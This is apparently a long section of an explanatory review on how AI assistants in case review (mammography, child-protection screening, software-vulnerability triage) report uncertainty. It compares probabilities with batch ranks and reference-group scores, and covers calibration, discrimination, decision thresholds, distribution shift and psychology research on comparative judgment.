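# Relative and absolute uncertainty reports from AI assistants in case review

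## What an AI assistant can say about a batch of cases

In case review, a person goes through a stream or batch of cases and decides what to do about each. Radiologists reading mammograms do this, as do call screeners in child-protection offices and lawyers sorting documents before a trial. Most cases usually turn out to be harmless, and the reviewer has limited time to find the few that are not.

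Increasingly, an AI assistant examines the same cases as the reviewer and reports which ones seem to deserve concern. The assistant may be a classifier trained for one task or a general language model. Either can report its assessment in two ways. An absolute report describes one case on its own, such as "12% likely to be positive". A relative report compares one case with others, such as "third of the ten now waiting" or "more worrying than the case next to it". The reviewer sees only the report, so its form may affect both the quality of the decisions and how much the reviewer relies on the assistant.

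"Positive" means whatever the reviewer wants to find, which in practice is often an event that shows up in records. For example, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in Pennsylvania, screens reports of possible child maltreatment with a tool that estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A high probability doesn't settle what to do. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) write in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts how likely a bad outcome is if nobody intervenes. People often read a high score as advice to intervene, but the score doesn't predict what would happen if they did.

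### Four decisions

The most modest use of a report is worklist prioritisation, which means using an AI output to change the order in which people read the waiting cases. It is usually meant to shorten the turnaround time for urgent cases, measured from a case's arrival (for a scan, the moment of imaging) to the finished report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies triage software separately from software for detection or diagnosis. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database defines triage software as programs that pick out or prioritise time-sensitive images but pass on nothing else from the image analysis. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* lists the device types for detection and diagnosis separately.

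Cases can be ranked by something other than probability. The chest X-ray system in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* sorts films into four levels, from normal to critical, solely to order the worklist. The level depends on what the software finds, so a collapsed lung is critical and a calcification is non-urgent. A film can therefore be low on the list even when the software is almost sure that it shows a finding.

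Deciding which cases to read at all is more serious than deciding what order to read them in, because reviewers can still catch a case that the AI misplaced if they read it late, but not if they never read it. Reviewers have to make this decision when the number of cases that arrive exceeds review capacity, the number that people have time to examine. Allegheny's screeners face a version of it, since the law lets them either open an investigation or dismiss the report for the referrals that their tool covers.

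A reviewer may also read every case but decide how closely to look at each one. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to assign each mammogram to one radiologist or two (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. The software also highlighted suspicious findings on the images, so it could also affect the last decision, which is what to conclude about the case.

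Reviewers often need to know whether a probability is above the threshold for acting, and a rank alone can't tell them. Helmus (2021) argues in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* that relative risk is enough for almost all decisions about sexual offenders, such as how to allocate treatment and supervision, but not for civil commitment, which keeps a person in detention after their sentence ends. In Washington state, the test for commitment is whether reoffending is "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50%.

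### Batch ranks and reference-group scores

Suppose an assistant examines ten cases on Monday and ten others on Tuesday, and each probability on Tuesday is exactly a tenth of its counterpart on Monday.

| Batch rank | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 6–10 (tied) | 0.02 each | 0.002 each |
| Expected positives | 1.40 | 0.14 |

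The ranks are identical on both days, but the expected number of positives (the sum of the probabilities) is 1.40 on Monday and 0.14 on Tuesday. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one positive is 84% on Monday and 13% on Tuesday.

A batch rank is a case's position among the cases now waiting, so it can change when the other cases change. A case with a probability of 0.02 comes third on Tuesday, but the same case would tie for last on Monday.

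A reference-group score is a case's position in a fixed past population. It may be a percentile or a ventile, which is one of twenty equal-sized bands ordered by predicted risk and usually numbered 1 to 20. The mammography software Transpara gives a score of this kind from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each point, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. Because the cut points don't change from day to day, Tuesday's cases would generally score lower than Monday's. The reviewer could then see that Tuesday was quiet, which a list of batch ranks would not show.

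The reference group has to stay fixed. Romanosky and Jacobs make this point about EPSS, a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each publicly known software flaw in the next 30 days, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*. In March 2022, a flaw with a probability of 10% was at about the 88th percentile of more than 170,000 flaws. If a security team recalculates the percentiles over only the flaws in its own network, it changes the percentiles but not the probabilities, and turns a reference-group score into something close to a batch rank.

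Evidence about how people use sorted worklists does not automatically apply to ventiles, or the reverse. A worker who sees the same 1-to-20 scale for a year can learn how often cases rated 19 prove serious. First place in a daily queue is a less stable guide, because it depends on which other cases are in the queue that day.

Absolute numbers can also be hard to interpret. In one system cited in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), which predicted patients' probability of dropping out, clinicians might not know whether a figure was high or low without the distribution across all patients. One remedy is to give both relative and absolute figures. A sample report in Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* places one man between the 12th and 31st percentiles of sexual offenders (a range, because many offenders share a score) and gives a five-year reoffending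 rate of 3.2% to 10.3% for men like him. It adds that this group reoffends at about two-thirds of the typical offender's rate. That figure is also relative, but a reader can convert it to a probability by multiplying it by the typical rate.

### Flags, categories and hedges

A flag is a yes-or-no mark that moves a case forward or draws attention to it. It is the coarsest kind of ranking because it sorts cases into only two groups, with no order within either. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* describes triage devices that put images the algorithm marks positive ahead of the rest. If the assistant flagged Monday's first three cases, the reviewer could not tell the case at 0.60 from the one at 0.20.

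Risk categories such as low, medium and high can be absolute or relative. Categories bounded by probabilities give a rough absolute report, while those bounded by percentiles give a rough reference-group score. With percentiles, a fixed share of the reference population lands in the top category however small the actual danger. *EPSS Quantile Binning as an SSVC Amplifier*, from the security organisation CERT/CC, works through a rule that raises the priority of every vulnerability above the median, and warns that the rule could move up half of all vulnerabilities. Any boundary also separates nearly identical cases. Romanosky and Jacobs note that a cut at 0.5 treats a probability of 0.499 the same as 0.001, and 0.501 the same as 0.999.

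Some vendors attach an expected frequency to each category, which adds an absolute report to a coarse score. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested these frequencies for Transpara on 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins. The vendor expected cancer in 16.7% of examinations in the "elevated" category. Among women with no earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips (small markers that stay in the breast), the share was 13.6%, close to the vendor's figure. It was only 5.5% among women with earlier surgery and 4.9% among those with clips, although cancer was about equally common in all three groups overall. Within each group, cancer was still most common in the elevated category and least common in the low one, but the absolute risk in the elevated category differed between groups.

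The category's size had also changed. It held roughly a tenth of examinations in the version used in the Swedish analysis, and 3.1% of the women without surgery or clips at Johns Hopkins, where the version and cut-offs were different. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is a score enough?* that a severity score alone has no inherent interpretation, partly because of changes between software versions. They propose showing locally measured error rates beside the score. In their illustration, 98% of examinations scoring 0.2 or more are normal, and 0.24% of those scoring less contain cancer. They present the idea that this improves radiologists' decisions as a hypothesis to be tested.

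Verbal hedges such as "probably" are absolute reports without a number. In *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, two radiologists working from basic MRI images were right in 96% of the cases where they chose "consistent with" and in 66% of those where they chose "equivocal/probably". So the words carried information about how sure the radiologists were of their answer, whether benign or malignant, but not about the chance of malignancy.

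### The probability of a positive and confidence in an answer

AI systems also report confidence in their own answers, which readers can easily mistake for the probability that the case is positive. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from breast imaging. An AI is 70% confident that a lesion belongs in the category "probably benign", which radiologists reserve for cancer risks of no more than about 2%, and 30% confident that it belongs in the next category up. If 1% of lesions in the lower category and 6% in the higher one are cancers, the probability that this lesion is cancer is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.025, or 2.5%. That is far below both confidence figures, but above the 2% ceiling for the category the AI rated most likely.

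When the only answers are yes and no, the probability of yes is the model's confidence if it answered yes, and one minus that confidence if it answered no. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* used this conversion with three language models, all long superseded, that looked for fractures in X-rays of children's wrists. The conversion is sound, but the models' answers and confidences were uninformative, so the resulting scores ranked the images no better than chance.

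Leaving out the conversion can put cases in the wrong order for review. On Monday, an assistant that answers yes or no would call the first case positive with confidence 0.60 and each of the last five negative with confidence 0.98, so sorting by confidence would reverse Monday's list. Selective accuracy, a model's accuracy on only the answers it is most confident about, can mislead in the same way. If Monday's probabilities are right, the assistant's expected accuracy is 88% over all ten answers and 98% over its five most confident ones, but those five are the cases that least need a reviewer.

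### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If EPSS gives a group of software flaws a 10% chance of attack within 30 days, about one in ten of them should be attacked in that time. Humpherys and Jones stress that calibration is a property of groups. A useless model can be perfectly calibrated, for example by giving every patient the population's average risk. The number is less reliable for a single patient. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) attributes massive uncertainty in individual predictions to the choice of model and to differences between patient populations, and argues that larger datasets alone will not remove it.

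Discrimination is how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.90, a randomly chosen broken wrist scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one nine times in ten. An assistant that gave Monday's cases Tuesday's probabilities would discriminate just as well, but its calibration would be off by a factor of ten.

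The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) uses the standard example of mammography, in which the base rate is 1% and the test catches 80% of cancers but also flags 10% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, which often surprises physicians.

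A model's probabilities reflect the base rate in the population it was built on, and base rates differ between places. In Humpherys and Jones's example, suppose the higher-risk category makes up 10% of lesions where the model was built and 40% at the clinic that uses it. The 70% for "probably benign" should then fall to 28%, and the cancer risk should rise from 2.5% to 4.6%. Helmus finds a similar weakness in real data: structured risk scales rank offenders reliably across diverse samples, but the reoffending rate at a given score varies between samples in ways that researchers do not fully understand. This counts in favour of relative reports, but it concerns only their accuracy and leaves open how people use them.

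### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is disregarding it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them in much the same way. Radiologists over-rely when they rightly think a scan is clear but recall the patient after the AI wrongly flags it. They under-rely when they miss a tumour and still send the patient home after the AI correctly flags it.

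Both examples depend on what the radiologist thought beforehand. Many studies record only the final decision. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) object in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that such studies cannot separate the AI's influence from a mistake the person would have made anyway. It is better to record an unaided decision first, so that researchers can count how often people switch when they are initially wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their decision when they are initially right and the AI is wrong.

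Even this design assumes an AI that gives answers, so it fits probabilities and ranks badly. If the assistant gives a case a 12% chance of being positive and the case proves positive, the assistant was not wrong, since about one in eight such cases should be positive. A rank of third out of ten is neither right nor wrong until someone decides how many cases to act on. Anyone comparing reliance on the two kinds of report must first choose a threshold or cut-off, and that choice will partly determine how much over-reliance they find.

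### The available evidence

No published study appears to have directly compared absolute and relative reports in a live AI-assisted review, so the evidence comes from work that varied something else. Statistical theory can establish how well an ideal reader could use each kind of report, which sets an upper limit for real readers. Psychology experiments test whether people judge more accurately when they compare cases or when they rate them one at a time, but the participants make the judgements themselves rather than receiving them from a machine. Experiments on language models test whether the models judge more accurately by comparing or by rating. Experiments on people reading risk reports provide the most direct evidence on reliance, but they use artificial tasks. Trials and observation of deployed systems show what happens to real patients and families, but a hospital or county that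 installs a ranking tends to change its workflow at the same time, and these studies usually compare the system with having no AI at all.

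## What a ranking keeps and what it discards

Sorting a batch of cases by probability keeps their order but discards the gaps between them and the general level of risk, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the ranking alone. Whether that loss matters depends on the decision, and statistical theory specifies fairly exactly when it does.

### Changes that leave the order alone

Suppose a model's scores all pass through a formula that gives higher outputs for higher inputs. The formula might halve every probability, square it or double its odds. (The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.20 means odds of 1 to 4.) No two cases change places, so the ranks stay as they were. The AUC stays the same too, because it depends only on comparisons between pairs of cases. With P positive and N negative cases there are P × N pairs with one of each, and

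AUC = (pairs in which the positive case scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (P × N).

Rescaling a model's probabilities can ruin their calibration without changing how they rank cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 among 894 women. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman's figure could exceed 1%, and surgeons who trusted the figures would never choose the more extensive operation that a malignant tumour requires.

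A good AUC does not guarantee a good ranking at the top of the list, which is the part a busy reviewer reads. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove that the AUC determines, for a given base rate, the recall (the share of positives that reviewers catch) averaged over every possible review capacity, from no cases to all of them. If π is the base rate, average recall = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC. Recall when reviewers can read 80% of cases therefore counts as much as recall when they can read 5%. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for finding language models' wrong answers to mathematics problems, one from the model's own judgement of its answer and the other from a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In one comparison the AUCs did not differ detectably, yet with capacity to review 5% of the answers, the classifier caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.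 *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) similarly warns that a classifier with high overall accuracy may still rank the most important cases poorly.

### The threshold for reviewing a case

Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FP the cost of a needless review and C_FN the cost of a miss. Reviewing the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the effort is wasted if the case is negative. Leaving it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Review is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > t, where

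t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Strictly, C_FN is the harm of leaving a positive case unreviewed minus the harm of reviewing it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer version of the formula with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes.

The formula also works in reverse. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. People can reasonably disagree about such ratios. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%, which means that some thought a miss 19 times as bad as needless extensive surgery and others only one and a half times as bad. All of them can use the same probability,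 whereas a flag has one person's threshold built into it.

If a miss is 24 times as bad as a needless review, t = 1/25 = 0.04. In the example of the two ten-case batches, five of Monday's cases and one of Tuesday's are above that threshold. A reviewer with only the ranks might adopt a rule such as "review the top three" and would then review three cases each day.

| | Review every case above 0.04 | Review the top three |
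|---|---|---|
| Reviews on Monday | 5 | 3 |
| Reviews on Tuesday | 1 | 3 |
| Expected positives found | 1.360 | 1.265 |
| Expected positives missed | 0.180 | 0.275 |
| Expected cost (needless review = 1) | 9.0 | 11.3 |

Both rules use six reviews over the two days. The threshold rule misses about a third fewer positives because it moves reviews from the quiet day to the busy one, a shift for which ranks within a batch provide no basis.

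Suppose the model doubles every case's odds. The ranks stay the same, but Tuesday's top three probabilities rise from 0.06, 0.035 and 0.02 to about 0.113, 0.068 and 0.039, so two cases are above the threshold instead of one. If the danger really has grown, reviewing the second case is worthwhile, and someone who saw only the ranks would not have known about the increase. If the model is wrong and the second case's true probability is still 0.035, reviewing it has an expected cost of 0.965, only slightly more than the 0.84 for leaving it.

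Larger errors raise the expected cost more. If the assistant gave Tuesday's cases Monday's probabilities, the reviewer would read five cases instead of one, and Tuesday's expected cost would rise from 2.9 to 5.1. The effect of an error depends on whether it moves cases across the threshold and how far their true probabilities lie from it. Flores and colleagues note that a score can support the right decision at a given threshold even if it is badly calibrated everywhere else.

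### Calibration and discrimination under new conditions

This advantage of probabilities matters less the more often they are badly wrong in practice. Models are usually used under new conditions when a hospital or agency adopts them, and conditions usually change again over time.

There is a theoretical reason to expect rankings to transfer to new settings better than probabilities do. If a disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it, Bayes' rule implies that every patient's odds rise by the same factor, as Flores and colleagues explain. The old ranking therefore remains correct, but the old probabilities are all too low.

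Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that this holds for only some kinds of prediction. A doctor making a diagnosis infers a disease from its effects, such as symptoms or marks on a scan. If a new clinic differs only in that more of its patients have the disease, discrimination should hold and calibration should fail. A prognosis usually goes from causes, such as age and cholesterol, to an effect, such as a later heart attack. If the new clinic differs only in that its patients are older, patients with the same risk factors should have the same risk as at the old clinic, so calibration should hold. Discrimination should change, because the patients may be more or less alike than before.

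Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory using 1,170 checks of how 342 cardiovascular models performed on new data. The variance of the change in AUC was about eight times as large among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the checks covered diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration. If the theory is right, it supports using ranks for reading scans much more than for child protection, where tools such as Allegheny's predict a future event.

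Real changes are rarely so pure. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is a prognostic model, yet its calibration failed. In Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Better surgery and aftercare may have contributed to the overprediction, since they would lower the risk of patients with the same recorded risk factors. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report this case among others and conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of place and time.

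Other studies show the same pattern. The lung-disease model in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80 in every setting but underestimated the average risk in London and in more recent patients. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, an American model ranked Norwegians about as well as newly built models did but overestimated their risk of high blood pressure. A simple recalibration corrected the probabilities without changing the ranking.

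Discrimination can deteriorate too. Across 104 cardiovascular models that Van Calster, Steyerberg and their co-authors discuss, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Only about a third of that fall occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for sepsis after abdominal surgery, includes one whose AUC dropped from 0.78 to 0.60. Only 9 of the review's 45 studies analysed calibration explicitly, so researchers often cannot tell whether discrimination or calibration deteriorated more.

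Nor does every loss of calibration affect decisions. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed models for three conditions at two German hospitals. AUCs were stable from year to year. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. Even where it shifted, the models' net benefit did not change detectably at the thresholds of interest. (Net benefit counts the positives found and subtracts the false alarms, each weighted by t/(1 − t).)

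The shift did matter when Google's mammography system ran silently alongside normal care at two London screening services in 2023, using thresholds based on images from 2016 (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and new images. But in its first weeks the system marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to reset the thresholds. A rule that recalled a fixed share of women each week would have avoided these high recall rates, but it would also have recalled the same share in a week with twice as many cancers.

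A distortion leaves a ranking unchanged only if it affects every case alike. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one commercial algorithm to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. A single cut-off of 23 out of 100 flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines, although screening had found cancer at similar rates in the two groups. Cancers found at screening had a median score of 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines. The best cut-off was 37 for Siemens and 16 for Philips, though the Philips figure rests on only 35 cancers. In a shared queue, a Siemens image scoring 30 would rank above a Philips image scoring 20, even though only the Philips image is above the best cut-off for its machine.

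Filtering cases before they reach the reviewer can also spoil calibration. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied a score for the relevance of advertisements at Microsoft. The score's average calibration error was below 2 percentage points when the model produced it, but about 8 points after later filters removed some advertisements. The filters used information about relevance that the score lacked. If the filters had used only the score, a calibrated score would have stayed calibrated. A clerk who removes obviously harmless referrals before an AI-assisted review could cause the same problem. Refitting the probabilities on the advertisements that survived the filters reduced the error by 60% in one region and 71% in another. This correction never reversed the order of two advertisements, so the filters had mostly damaged the probabilities rather than the ranking.

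### When a rank is enough

A rank is enough when capacity is fixed, all misses are equally bad, all needless reviews are equally bad, and the scores mean the same thing for every case. Suppose a reviewer can read exactly three cases today. If the chosen three leave out a case with a higher probability than one of those included, swapping the two lowers the expected number of misses and takes no more time. Once no such swap remains, the reviewer has the top three. Finding them requires only the order of the probabilities, which is why Gulati and Wunder say that this kind of selection does not require calibration. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* treats a fixed budget in the same way. The budget determines how many people get treatment, and the cut-off is the probability of the last person treated.

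Capacity has to be fixed for each batch, though, not just overall. In the two-day example, the reviewer had six reviews in total, and the top-three rule did worse because some of those reviews could be moved from Tuesday to Monday.

The argument also fails when harms are unequal. If a miss in Monday's fourth case would do five times as much damage as a miss in the second, leaving the fourth unread has the larger expected harm (0.10 × 5 = 0.50, against 0.35 × 1 = 0.35), so the fourth should be read first. Someone who knows only the ranks cannot make this comparison, because if the fourth case had a probability of 0.05, its expected harm would be 0.25 and the second should be read first.

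The same difficulty arises when several conditions compete for one queue. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) describes a department with two AI devices, one for blocked arteries in the brain and one for bleeding around it. The department cannot tell from the two rankings how the top case on one list compares with the top case on the other. One solution is a hierarchy, in which radiologists first read everything flagged for the more time-sensitive condition. This puts a doubtful flag for that condition ahead of a near-certain flag for the other. Calibrated probabilities and an estimate of the harm that delay does in each condition would let the department compare the two cases.

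A batch may also have nothing wrong in it. On Tuesday the chance of no positives is about 87%, but one case still ranks first. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) studies a selection rule that addresses this weakness by limiting both the number of items selected and the expected share of false selections among them. When good candidates are scarce, the limit on false selections can end the selection before capacity runs out, but applying it requires probabilities as well as a ranking.

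### Ranking by benefit instead of risk

Even a perfect ranking by risk may be the wrong order for review, because a review aims to improve what happens next and the riskiest case is not always the one it would help most. For example, a referral with a probability of 0.60 may concern a family that a caseworker already visits every week. A review might achieve more for a family at 0.20 that nobody has seen.

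One way to estimate the expected benefit of a review is to multiply the probability that the case is positive, the chance that a review would prevent the harm, and the size of the harm, then subtract the cost of the review. If the reviewer has a fixed number of hours and some cases take longer than others, it makes sense to rank cases by expected harm prevented per hour. Ranking by risk gives the same order as ranking by benefit only if the other quantities are equal across cases, or at least rise and fall with risk.

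Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined how closely risk and benefit are related in five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. People at higher risk benefited more on average in most of the trials, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. To test how useful good estimates of benefit would be, they gave a model part of the outcome data in advance. Choosing people by estimated benefit then did substantially better than choosing them by risk. It still did better when the estimates were biased, and when the hypothetical policymaker gave extra weight to helping people at high risk.

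In most of the trials, however, the information a real agency would have was not enough to estimate accurately who would benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives further reasons why agencies use risk instead. Benefit is harder to estimate, because nobody observes the same person both with and without help, and giving priority to those in most danger fits common ideas about who deserves it. The paper also describes an unemployment programme where the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the programme's services helped, so even a very accurate ranking by risk would have been of little use for deciding whom to help.

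Gulati and Wunder found a smaller gap between finding errors and fixing them. When used to choose 5% of the answers for review, their classifier caught more errors than the model's own judgement in all six settings. In only one of two experiments was it better than the model's own judgement at choosing 10% of the problems for the model to retry. A wrong answer can stay wrong on the second attempt, so the answers most likely to be wrong are not necessarily the ones most worth retrying.

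### Ranks too close to call

A model estimates probabilities from limited data, and a small change in the data can make neighbouring cases swap places in the ranking. A list numbered from 1 to 10 doesn't show this, since the step from first to second looks the same whether the gap between their probabilities is large or negligible.

Statisticians can attach a confidence interval to a rank. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) ranks political parties by their support, starting with confidence intervals for the differences between all relevant pairs. An item's best possible rank is one more than the number of items clearly above it, and its worst is the total number of items minus the number clearly below it. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops such intervals for a broad class of statistical and machine-learning models.

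Suppose the assistant can tell two of Monday's cases apart only if the odds of one are at least four times the odds of the other.

| Batch rank | Probability | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2–4 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 3–5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4–10 |
| 6–10 (tied) | 0.02 each | 5–10 |

Only the first two cases certainly belong in the top three. Either the third or the fourth could take the remaining place, so a reviewer who stops after three chooses between them almost arbitrarily. The software package *csranks* (2024) can calculate which items might be among the top few, which here would be four cases.

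Bands of tied cases are easier to read than intervals, but any division into bands distorts the evidence. The assistant can tell the first case from the third, but cannot tell either from the second. A boundary between the second and third would exaggerate their difference, and a band containing all three would hide the difference between the first and third. When capacity runs out partway through a band, Gulati and Wunder choose at random among the tied items. In case review, priority could instead go to the cases where a miss would do more harm.

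Rank intervals describe uncertainty about the probabilities, but the outcomes would be uncertain even if the probabilities were exact. If Monday's first two cases are independent and exactly one is positive, there is a 26% chance that it is the second.

### Whether a probability already contains the ranking

Choosing between probabilities and a ranking is largely unnecessary, because anyone who has calibrated probabilities can sort them to get the ranking. The probabilities don't even need to be calibrated for this, since probabilities that are all too high by the same rule sort into the same order as correct ones.

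Calibrated probabilities may not rank cases usefully. A model that gives every case the average risk is calibrated but does not rank them at all. Rounding can create ties too, as when an assistant describes most cases as "about 2%". The reviewer also needs the other cases' probabilities to tell whether a case at 6% is the most worrying of the day.

An ideal reader who has a distinct probability for every case in a batch can do everything that a reader of the corresponding ranks can do. The probabilities also let the reader apply a threshold, weigh unequal harms and recognise a day when few cases need attention. This holds only if the ranking was made by sorting those probabilities. An assistant that compares cases directly might produce a better order than its own probabilities imply, and its ranking would then contain information that the probabilities lack.

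## Psychology experiments on comparing cases and rating them singly

For about a century, psychologists have asked whether people judge more accurately when they compare things than when they rate them one at a time, and many think they do. The question matters for case review because experts often supply the labels an AI assistant learns from, and because reviewers with an assistant still form their own opinions. But the participants in these experiments made all the comparisons themselves rather than receiving them from a machine, so the results are only indirect evidence on over-reliance and under-reliance.

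### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published a theory of how people compare things that they can't measure, such as the seriousness of crimes. He assumed that the same object makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that these impressions scatter around an average in a bell curve. A person comparing two objects picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, the impressions of every object scatter independently and equally widely, with a standard deviation of σ. If the average impressions of cases A and B are a and b, then

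P(A seems more serious than B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √2 comes from the fact that both impressions vary.

People should put two cases in the right order 76% of the time if the averages are one σ apart, and 92% of the time if they are two σ apart. Researchers usually use the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap from the choices. If people choose A over B 76% of the time, A is about one σ more serious. A large number of choices can therefore produce a scale that shows how far apart the cases are as well as their order. The scale has no natural zero, because adding ten to every case's average would not change any of the choices. Like a batch rank, it leaves out the general level of seriousness.

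The law does not imply that comparing is easier than rating. A comparison contains the random error of two impressions, while a rating contains the error of only one. Comparison helps when some of the error affects both cases equally and cancels out. Suppose each score a reviewer gives is the sum of the case's true severity, the reviewer's leniency, and an error specific to that case. Subtracting one of the reviewer's scores from another removes the leniency but combines the two specific errors.

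| Spread of leniency between reviewers | Spread of case-specific errors | Disagreement about one case's score | Disagreement about the gap between two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 3.2 points | 2 points |
| 1 point | 2 points | 3.2 points | 4 points |

All the figures are standard deviations. Comparing cases reduces disagreement in the first row, where reviewers differ mainly in leniency, and increases it in the second, where they differ mainly about particular cases.

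Sorting a single reviewer's ratings removes the effect of constant leniency just as direct comparison does. Direct comparison should help more when several reviewers' ratings go into one list, when a reviewer's standard drifts during the day, or when the rating scale is too coarse to separate similar cases.

### How many levels people can identify

Limits on memory are another reason to prefer comparison. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people are surprisingly bad at absolute identification, which means judging where an item falls on a scale without other items to compare it with. In a typical experiment, participants hear one tone at a time from a numbered set and say which number it is. They make many mistakes when the set is large, even if they can easily tell any two neighbouring tones apart.

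*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) collects estimates of this limit, in bits, for many kinds of sensation. Perfectly identifying two equally likely items takes one bit, four items take two bits, and eight items take three.

| What people identified | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | about 3 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | about 3 |
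| Pitch of a tone | 1.6–2.3 | 3–5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4–3.0 | 5–8 |
| Hue | 3.1–3.5 | 9–11 |

Spreading the items further apart barely improves performance once people can distinguish neighbouring items. In one experiment, widening the range of tones from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz had almost no effect. Practice helped only a little in most studies, although one found a larger gain.

Placing cases in twenty equal bands without error would take 4.3 bits, more than almost any of the limits that Stewart and colleagues list, so people would probably struggle to assign ventiles by eye. The analogy is loose, because the tones in these experiments differ in only one respect, and Miller noted that people can identify many more items that differ in several ways, as faces do. Scans and referrals also differ in many ways, but a reviewer has to reduce these differences to one level of concern. If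 an AI assistant computes the ventiles, the reviewer only has to understand the result.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that people don't store absolute magnitudes. In their model, a person takes the correct answer for the previous item and adds the perceived difference between that item and the new one. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one seems two steps higher, the person answers 6. The model can account for the limit on identification, and for why answers lean towards the previous item and, more weakly, away from earlier ones. It also fits an experiment in which neighbouring volumes were easier to tell apart when each tone was close in volume to the one before.

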